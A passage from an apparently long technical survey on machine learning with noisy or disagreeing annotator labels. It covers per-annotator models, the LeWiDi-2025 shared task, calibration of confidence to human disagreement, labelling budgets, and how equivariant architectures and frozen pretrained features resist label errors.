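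A soft label shows what share of annotators disagreed with the majority, but not which ones. Davani and colleagues kept that information by using one shared BERT model with a small output layer for each annotator. During training, only the output layers of annotators who had labelled the text contributed to the loss. For a new text, every output layer predicted a label, and the majority label became the answer.

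Their main test used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 social-media posts labelled by 18 annotators, with at least three for most posts. The F1 score for predicting the majority's label rose from 57.3% with ordinary training to 59.5%. The new model raised fewer false alarms. Of the posts it flagged, 59% were hateful according to the majority, compared with 50% with ordinary training. But it found only 60% of the hateful posts, down from 69%. Training 18 separate models did worse than ordinary training, at 53.5%, presumably because each was trained on only one person's labels.

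On GoEmotions, the method brought no clear benefit and did worse than ordinary training on four of six emotions. Davani and colleagues attributed this to annotators with few labels, so they repeated the test with only the 53 of 82 annotators who had given more than 1,000 labels each. The method then did better on four emotions, each by less than a point, but both methods averaged 45.3% over all six.

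### The 2025 shared task

Leonardelli and colleagues organised the third Learning with Disagreements shared task (LeWiDi), a competition on common data. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. Task A was to predict the distribution of answers to each item, and Task B was to predict the label each annotator gave.

The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony in nine languages, paraphrases and the NLI items from *VariErr NLI*. For Task A, the organisers scored the sarcasm and paraphrase ratings by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move along the scale to turn the prediction into the real distribution. If everyone rates a reply 4 and the model predicts that everyone will rate it 2, the distance is 2. For irony, they added up the differences between predicted and real shares, so predicting 50:50 for a 70:30 split scores 0.4. NLI used a similar measure that allows several labels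 per person. For Task B, they used the error rate or, for ratings, the average error as a share of the scale's range.

The table compares two teams with a baseline that gives every item the most frequent answer from the training data. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Task A: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter | Task B: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
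| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrases | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| NLI | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL won both tasks overall. Its team fine-tuned a large language model, then put as many of an annotator's past labels as possible into the prompt and asked for that person's label on the new item. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), also used past labels as examples, ten per annotator. The twinhter team came third with a BERT-based model trained on pairs of a text and an annotator. All three teams predicted each annotator's label first, then combined the predictions into a distribution for Task A.

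On irony, the margin over the baseline was small. In Task B, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the baseline, with an error rate of 28.9% compared with 31.6%. In Task A, its predicted share of "ironic" answers was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Part of that error was unavoidable, because most exchanges had only about five annotators. If each reply seemed ironic to 30% of all people, a model that predicted exactly 30% would still differ from the share among five annotators by 17 points on average.

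The margins were much larger on paraphrases and NLI, where the same four people labelled all 500 items and explained their answers. The three leading teams gave those explanations to their models. An explanation can reveal its writer's label, so these results may not hold for items without explanations.

Some teams also tried data augmentation, with mixed results. PromotionGo tied for first place on irony in Task A after swapping words, rephrasing texts and translating them into nine languages and back. NLP-ResTeam found that augmentation helped on the two small datasets. Opt-ICL's extra training on more than 40 other datasets helped only on irony. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* also warns that a method that leads on one measure may not lead on another.

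Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well these methods predict new annotators' answers.

### Reasoning and disagreement

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had language models predict what share of annotators would choose a given label for hate speech, emotions or the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and related reasoning models, whose training rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, with ordinary chat models of the same sizes.

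On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the real share in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Yet asking the chat models to write out their reasoning first improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was probably not the problem. In 85% of the cases that Ni and colleagues read closely, the reasoning models focused on the annotation guideline, as if everyone would apply it in the same way. The chat models focused more on differences between people.

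Neither kind of model did well on these items. On each item, between a third and a half of the annotators had chosen the less popular answer, so always guessing 50% would be off by at most 17 points. Averaged over model sizes, the language models were off by 19 to 29 points.

Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels often predicted disagreement better than language models did. On hate speech, DeBERTa's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the real disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. On chatbot answers, the best language model did better, with a correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.02 for DeBERTa.

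A language model's estimate can still be more useful than a few human labels. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. One estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from members of the group. This is plausible because, with a 70:30 split, the average of five labels has an expected squared error of 0.21/5 = 0.042, and an estimate that is always off by 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04. But adding more labels keeps reducing the error of their average, while asking the same model again does little to reduce the model's error.

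### Teaching a model when to be unsure

In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a language model to give a label, a short rationale and a confidence score that matches the share of people who agree.

During fine-tuning, contested labels get less weight. A label with 70% agreement gets half the weight of a unanimous one, while the rationale, which should mention reasons for disagreement, gets more weight. A round of reinforcement learning then rewards good rationales and accurate confidence. For the email with a 7:3 split, answering "rude" with a confidence of 0.7 gets the full confidence reward of 1, and a confidence of 0.95 gets 0.75.

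The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The confidence error is the average gap between the model's probabilities and people's shares.

| Dataset | Measure | Majority labels only | Rationale and confidence added | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Accuracy | 85.1% | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Sarcasm | Confidence error | 0.313 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| Positive or negative emotion | Accuracy | 83.6% | 81.7% | 85.2% |
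| Positive or negative emotion | Confidence error | 0.188 | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Offensiveness | Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.9% | 83.3% |
| Offensiveness | Confidence error | 0.240 | 0.193 | 0.169 |

Most of the improvement in confidence estimates came from including rationales and confidence scores in ordinary fine-tuning. This reduced accuracy, and the rest of the method mainly restored it. The improvement carried over only partly to a different task. A Qwen model trained on emotions had a confidence error of 0.30 on sarcasm, compared with 0.42 without any training and 0.15 after training on sarcasm.

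One label and a confidence score describe the whole distribution only when there are two possible labels. With more labels, the score does not show how the remaining people would answer.

### Careless annotators, short records and single answers

The strongest reason for caution is that carelessness also causes disagreement, and soft labels include misclicks as if they were opinions. Ni and colleagues tried to limit this by counting an item as divisive only if at least two annotators dissented. If five annotators each misclick 10% of the time on a question with an obvious answer, at least one dissents on 41% of items, but two or more dissent on only 8%. The rule removes most accidental disagreement, although 8% of a large dataset is still many items. It also discards sincere views held by only one annotator. Plank lists separating errors from real variation as an open problem.

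Models of individual annotators need many labels from each person, especially if one answer is rare. In GoEmotions, annotators marked only 1.6% of comments as fearful on average, so someone who labeled 100 comments would have supplied one or two examples of fear. Ignatev and colleagues' second place suggests that prompting a large language model with ten past labels reduces this problem. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead groups annotators who tend to agree, so that the model has more labels for each group than for each person. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) notes that few studies have examined the trade-off between more annotators, more labels and more texts.

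A third, practical difficulty is that a moderation system must either show a post or hide it, even when people disagree about it. But the system can make that choice after the model has predicted the disagreement, and it doesn't have to follow the majority. A children's forum might hide any post that at least 30% of people would find hateful, while a news site might set the threshold at 70%. Both sites need an estimate of that percentage, which majority labels don't provide.

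A system can also use the predictions to decide when to ask a person. In Davani and colleagues' hate-speech test, the average variance among the 18 predicted labels was 0.049 when the final answer was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. Those values correspond to splits of about 95:5 and 78:22. But some wrong answers were nearly unanimous, so a system that sent a moderator only the posts with divided predictions would miss them.

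### More labels per item or more items?

A team with a budget of 12,000 labels could label 12,000 texts once or 4,000 texts three times. These are the two basic designs in *Clean or Annotate* (2021). In the linear regression of Yang and colleagues, both designs have the same excess risk. One label on each of N items, with noise variance σ², gives an excess risk of dσ²/N. Three labels on each of N/3 items reduce the noise variance to σ²/3, but there are only a third as many items, so the risk is d(σ²/3)/(N/3), which also equals dσ²/N.

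Labeling more texts once is better than labeling fewer texts several times if annotators share some of their errors. Suppose half the variance is common to everyone who reads a given text, as in the earlier example of the essay raters. The average of three labels then has a variance of σ²/2 + σ²/6 = 2σ²/3, and the risk with N/3 texts is 2dσ²/N, twice as high as with single labels. Unlike repeated labels, new texts also add new subjects and wording.

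Evidence from emotion labels also favours labelling more remarks over collecting several labels for each. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, predicted one annotator's label for a remark from other people's labels for the same remark. On IEMOCAP, the first of those labels lowered the log loss by 0.583 and the second by only 0.221. Two labels on one remark therefore lower the loss by 0.804 in total, while one label on each of two remarks lowers it by 1.166. On two other dialogue datasets, the second label also lowered the loss by only about a third as much as the first. However, these gains are for remarks that people had labelled, and they don't measure a trained model's accuracy on new ones.

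Repeated labels have advantages that the linear model leaves out. For example, they improved loss correction in Feng and colleagues' test, but the set of images stayed the same, so ten labels per image cost ten times as much as one. Kohli's experiment also kept the items fixed, so neither experiment settles how to divide a budget. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) compared ways of dividing a limited budget for marking objects in document pages and chest X-rays. Repeated labels did not always bring a significant advantage there, but they could help when the budget was tight.

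A team can also choose which people to ask for ratings. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) combined a language model's ratings of offensiveness with a small number of human ones, and collected more human ratings from the age groups whose ratings the model predicted worst. Compared with choosing annotators at random, this reduced the error in the estimated average rating for people aged 50 and over from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but raised the error averaged over all age groups from 3.9 to 6.0 points.

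Test items need repeated labels even if training items do not, because three labels give a poor estimate of how divided people are. With 12,000 labels, a team could use 10,000 as single labels for training and the other 2,000 to label 100 test items 20 times each. If people split 70:30 on a test item, the standard error of the estimated share would be about 0.10 with 20 labels, compared with 0.26 with three.

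## Do architecture and pretrained features protect against label noise?

Architecture and pretrained features can both protect a model, because they limit which label errors it can fit. On photographs labelled by people, a plain linear classifier on frozen pretrained features beat most methods designed for noisy labels. The protection depends on whether the architecture's assumptions are true and whether the features contain the information that determines the label. Neither corrects a mistake that most annotators share.

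### An invariance that training cannot undo

Suppose a model classifies microscope images of cells, which have no natural top or bottom. An ordinary network f can learn this from rotated copies. Alternatively, the designer can define the model's output as the average over four quarter-turns of the image, where R is a turn of 90 degrees:

F(x) = [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)]/4.

Rotating the image only changes the order of the four terms, so F gives the same output whatever the weights of f are, even before training. Augmentation does not guarantee this. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) reports that a network trained on rotated images still changed its confidence in the right answer as a test image was rotated.

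Most image networks already contain a related assumption. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so when an object moves, the filter's responses move with it. This is called equivariance, meaning that the output changes in step with the input. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

An invariant model can still memorise a wrong label. If somebody labels a diseased cell "healthy", F can learn that error and will then repeat it for all four orientations. But label errors can't make F's predictions vary with orientation, because F cannot respond to orientation.

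### Where the label noise enters

In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) calculated how much such a restriction reduces error. They assume that the alterations never change the correct answer and that all versions of an input are equally common. Averaging a model's outputs over the versions then lowers its expected squared error by exactly the variance of those outputs. Suppose the correct value is 1 and a network gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 for four rotations of an image. The average squared error is 0.105. The mean output, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.015 is the variance of the four outputs.

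For linear regression with d independent Gaussian features and n examples, where n is greater than d + 1, the expected gain is

σ² × dim A/(n − d − 1).

Here σ² is the label-noise variance and dim A is the number of directions that the invariance removes. The gain is proportional to σ², so it would be zero with perfect labels. If there are fewer examples than features, the gain has a second term that does not depend on noise, so invariance helps even with perfect labels. The gain has no upper limit when n is close to d, where ordinary least squares is most sensitive to label errors.

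In the earlier example with 50 examples, 30 features and a noise variance of 1, 25 of the features were irrelevant. Ordinary least squares has an expected excess error of 30/19 = 1.58 on new inputs. (The earlier figure of 0.60 was for the training inputs.) Averaging the fitted model over sign changes of the 25 irrelevant features removes 25/19 of this error and leaves 0.26. Dropping those features before training lowers the error to 5/44 = 0.11, because the model no longer has to estimate their weights alongside the other five.

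Training on sign-flipped copies cancels those weights and also gives 0.11. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, cites Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem as showing a gap between invariant and augmented models, but the theorem compares an invariant model with one trained without augmentation. Complete augmentation can match built-in invariance, at least in linear regression.

### Can augmented networks catch up?

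With augmentation, large ordinary networks can match equivariant ones if they train for long enough. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how simulated solid objects move and collide. One version was equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. With few simulations, the ordinary version did much worse, but augmentation closed the gap when training lasted thousands of epochs. *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (2022) reports a similar result for digits projected onto a sphere. A sufficiently large ordinary network trained on rotated copies performed about as well as an equivariant one.

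Augmentation made no difference when Brehmer and colleagues' networks saw each simulation only once. In that setting, the equivariant network had about half the loss at every amount of compute they tried. However, they measured compute in theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in actual training time.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariant architectures grew with scale. Their models learned to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms from 34 million training examples, mostly in a single pass. Adding a "symmetry loss", which is the ordinary loss on rotated molecules with correspondingly rotated forces, did not provide the same benefit as an equivariant architecture. This is a form of augmented training, and its weak effect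 fits Brehmer and colleagues' result for a single pass.

Augmentation sometimes outperforms built-in symmetry when data are scarce. On CIFAR-10, *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) found that networks trained on mirrored images did better than networks exactly invariant to mirroring when the training set was small or medium-sized. The study attributes this to a regularising effect of the random alterations, which faded as the training set grew. On a standard set of small molecules, *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) also found that an augmented model was sometimes more accurate with little data, although the equivariant model improved faster as data were added.

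A team can also combine the two approaches by averaging an augmented network's outputs over altered versions of each test input. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* ranks this averaging above augmentation alone, and augmentation alone above using neither. In Adly's experiment, averaging made the augmented network match the invariant one exactly, including its accuracy after each epoch. They matched because Adly's augmented network already averaged its outputs over all rotations *before* computing the training loss, which is equivalent to training the invariant model. Ordinary augmentation computes a separate loss for each copy.

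Most of these comparisons used correct labels. Adly's included 5% label noise and replaced up to 30% of the training labels with those of a different pattern. The estimated data saving from the correct symmetry kept at least 88% of its size, but the more conservative of its two confidence intervals included zero.

### Architectures that fit the task better than the errors

An architecture can favour the correct answer without assuming an exact symmetry. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, call this alignment. They divide the correct function into steps and match each step to one module of the network. The alignment score is the largest number of examples any module needs to learn its step, so a lower score means better alignment.

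One task was to find the largest number of links at any node of a graph. The best-aligned network adds up messages from each node's neighbours, then takes the maximum over all nodes. Its trainable parts only have to learn to send the number 1 along each link, because the architecture does the counting and comparing.

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of a network's features by freezing the trained network and fitting a linear model to its features with a small set of correct labels, usually 10% of the data. In the link-counting task, they added random errors with a mean of 10 to every training label. The network's predictions were badly wrong, but the linear model's error was below 5%. So a small set of correct labels can remove a bias shared by every training label, provided the features still separate the examples.

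In a second task, the correct label was the largest value stored at any node, and the wrong labels gave the largest number of links at any node. A network that ignores links cannot fit those wrong labels. Refitting the last step on correct labels cut this network's error tenfold and another well-aligned network's error a thousandfold. The link-counting network, which was aligned with the wrong labels, barely improved.

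These feature tests don't always show what a network learned from noisy labels. The network that ignores links had an error of about 0.00005 with random weights and 0.00001 after training on correct labels. The link-counting network's errors were 54 before training and 3 after. Much of the first network's success therefore came from its design alone.

Their theorem covers label errors that depend on the same features as the correct answer, as when annotators confuse cats with dogs. According to the theorem, a well-aligned network can learn features from noisy labels that are as good as those it learns from clean ones. The proof trains the modules one at a time and gives the early ones correct intermediate answers as targets, which ordinary training doesn't provide. The theorem therefore assumes much of what it is meant to explain.

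The image experiments are better evidence. They compared a ResNet with a fully connected network, whose architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Uniform" noise replaces labels at random, and "flipped" noise changes them to the next class.

| Training labels | Network | Ordinary training | DivideMix | DivideMix features, last layer refitted on correct labels |
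|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | Fully connected | 41.0 | 55.2 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | ResNet | 58.5 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flipped | Fully connected | 15.1 | 22.3 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flipped | ResNet | 45.2 | 55.2 | 74.8 |

DivideMix gained 36 points with the ResNet on CIFAR-10 but only 14 with the fully connected network. Refitting helped most with flipped labels, because the ResNet had learned to separate the classes but assigned the wrong labels to many of them. The correct labels alone do not explain the gain from refitting, since DivideMix reached only 55.4% on CIFAR-100 with 40% flipped labels when it received the same correct labels during training.

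The ranking reversed when Li, Zhang and colleagues changed the task. They added a pink pixel to each CIFAR-10 image and made its position the correct label. They then replaced 75% of the labels with the ordinary image class, such as "cat". The fully connected network scored 60.2% and a convolutional one 27.0%. Convolutions are good at recognising objects such as cats, so the convolutional network learned the wrong labels more easily.

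### How much signal the noisy labels contain

In *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly noisy labels still point to the right answer for a single input. For each rival class, they divide the top label's lead over that rival in the noisy labels by the corresponding lead in the correct probabilities. They call the smallest ratio the relative signal strength.

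Suppose an image certainly shows a dog, and annotators label it "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 30% and "fish" 10%. In the noisy labels, "dog" leads "cat" by 0.3 and "fish" by 0.5. With correct labels it would lead both by 1, so the signal strength is 0.3. If the most common label is wrong, as with Clothing1M's sweaters, the signal strength is zero.

Let ε be the share of inputs whose signal strength is κ or less. With K classes and n noisy labels, no method can guarantee an excess error rate below roughly

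(K − 1)ε/K + c/(κ√n),

where c is a constant. Choosing the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels, with no correction at all, has an excess error of at most about

ε + C√(V/n)/κ,

apart from logarithmic factors. C is another constant, and V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The two limits are close, so in the worst case ignoring the noise is nearly the best possible strategy. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reached a similar conclusion for two classes.

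With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, κ is 0.556, the same factor by which the noise shrank the differences between models under a symmetric loss. Keeping the second term unchanged takes about 1/0.556² = 3.2 times as many labels as it would with perfect labels. Adding noisy labels cannot reduce the first term, ε; only correct labels or extra knowledge about the errors could.

The result is less reassuring for subjective labels. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues prove that only symmetric noise preserves the most likely answer for *every* split of opinion. Suppose 55% of people find an email rude, but a faulty interface records one in five "rude" answers as "not rude" and records every "not rude" answer correctly. Only 44% of the recorded answers are then "rude", so the majority has changed. Signal strength also concerns only the most likely answer, so a high value doesn't mean a model can recover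 how divided people are.

### A linear classifier on frozen features

The second term of the upper limit explains why ignoring noise usually fails with large networks, whose flexibility V is enormous. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained only a linear classifier. They passed each CIFAR image through a pretrained network once, stored the features and fitted logistic regression to the noisy labels. They used no augmentation at this stage and chose the settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels.

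The table gives test accuracy in per cent on the human labels from Wei and colleagues. DINOv2 is a large image model that Meta trained without labels. ProMix, the strongest specialised method in the comparison, trains its networks on the CIFAR images.

| Features or method | CIFAR-10N Aggregate | CIFAR-10N Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw pixels | 40.73 | 38.43 | 16.61 |
| Linear, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 89.18 | 85.32 | 62.89 |
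| Linear, ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR without labels | 91.78 | 87.84 | 57.95 |
| Linear, DINOv2 | 98.69 | 95.71 | 83.17 |
| ProMix | 97.65 | 96.34 | 73.79 |

The DINOv2 classifier beat ProMix on every label set except Worst. Much of this advantage comes from the images Meta used to train DINOv2, which ProMix did not have. A fairer measure of noise resistance is how much accuracy a model loses compared with training on correct labels. The DINOv2 classifier lost 3.5 points on the Worst labels, whereas Wei and colleagues' ordinary network lost 15. On CIFAR-100N, the DINOv2 classifier still lost almost ten points.

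The small loss on the Worst labels fits the theory. About 40% of those labels are wrong, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most 4% of images. With artificial symmetric errors, accuracy was 99.1% at a 50% error rate, 95.5% at 80%, and 10.1% at 90%, where the signal strength reaches zero. With artificial errors that depended on the image, accuracy was only 74.7% at a 50% error rate.

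A linear classifier resists memorisation because it has few parameters. ResNet-50 gives 2,048 features per image, so a ten-class classifier has 20,490 parameters to fit 50,000 labels, while the full network has more than 20 million. To memorise a ship labelled "truck", training would have to change weights that the classifier also uses for thousands of other pictures. This protection is weaker with small datasets. With 1,000 labelled images, 2,048 features are generally enough to fit every label, right or wrong, unless a penalty keeps the weights small.

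Training the whole network afterwards can remove the protection, as this second comparison shows.

| Starting features | Training labels | Linear classifier only | Whole network trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | Correct | 90.17 | 95.94 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | Aggregate, 9% wrong | 89.18 | 92.03 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | Worst, 40% wrong | 85.32 | 71.88 |
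| DINOv2, small version | Correct | 96.09 | 98.23 |
| DINOv2, small version | Aggregate, 9% wrong | 94.80 | 93.29 |
| DINOv2, small version | Worst, 40% wrong | 91.14 | 67.42 |

Full training improved both networks when the labels were correct, but when 40% were wrong, it lowered the ResNet's score by 13 points and DINOv2's by almost 24. Pretraining alone therefore gives limited protection if the noisy labels can still change the features. The same problem may explain why Qwen2 did so badly after fine-tuning on film reviews with 40% of their labels flipped.

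Robust losses added little once the features were frozen. On the Worst labels, the sigmoid loss raised accuracy from 95.71% to 96.66%, but on CIFAR-100N ordinary cross-entropy did better than every alternative tested.

Augmentation still contributes to this success. Like SimCLR, DINOv2 learns largely by matching its outputs for different crops of the same image. This training uses no labels, so the crops can't repeat labeling errors.

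### Why moderate noise leaves the main pattern intact

In *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?* (2025), Si, Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with correct labels and again with increasing amounts of label noise, then split each network's last-layer weights into directions ordered by strength. When the probability of flipping a label was at most 0.1, the strongest directions and the accuracy hardly changed. At higher probabilities, the strongest directions shifted and accuracy fell.

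The analysis treats the features as fixed and fits the last layer by ridge regression, which resembles training on frozen features. The upper limit on the change in the weights is proportional to √p, so raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 only doubles the limit. The main directions stay close to the originals if the change in the weights is small compared with the gap in strength between the main directions and the weaker ones.

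In the paper's theory, the flip probability p applies separately to every class. With 100 classes and p = 0.1, an image would gain about ten wrong labels while usually keeping the right one, which is different from 10% of labels being wrong. The experiment suggests that a network can pick out a consistent correct label among many scattered wrong ones, which is easier than learning from a single label that may be wrong.

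### False assumptions and missing features

Building a false assumption into the architecture can be worse than building in no assumption. Adly tested a network that averaged over the same number of rotations as the correct model, but by the wrong angles. Each time the number of rotations doubled, the amount of data this network needed relative to an unconstrained network grew by a factor of about 1.7. Adly expresses more confidence in this result than in the finding that the correct symmetry helps.

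More labels cannot fix a model whose architecture has the wrong invariance built in. A digit classifier that is invariant to half-turns has to give a 6 and a 9 nearly the same output, even after training on a million correct labels. A team that introduced this invariance through augmentation could remove the rotated copies and retrain the same network, or reduce the weight of the consistency loss if it used one.

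Frozen features have a similar limit. If a network has learned to give every crop of a photograph the same features, those features may not contain information about the photograph's composition. If they don't, no classifier trained on them could predict ratings that depend on composition. Features of the text alone also cannot be used to predict which annotator will find an email rude, so some models have a separate output for each annotator.

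Feng and colleagues found that training only the last layer, instead of the whole network, helped their combined method on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise but lowered its accuracy by ten points on Clothing1M, where the classes look more alike. Weak features may also explain this result.

Before choosing an approach, a team can train a linear classifier on the pretrained features with a small set of carefully checked labels. If the classifier does badly, the features probably lack something the task needs, and a noise-resistant loss will not supply it.
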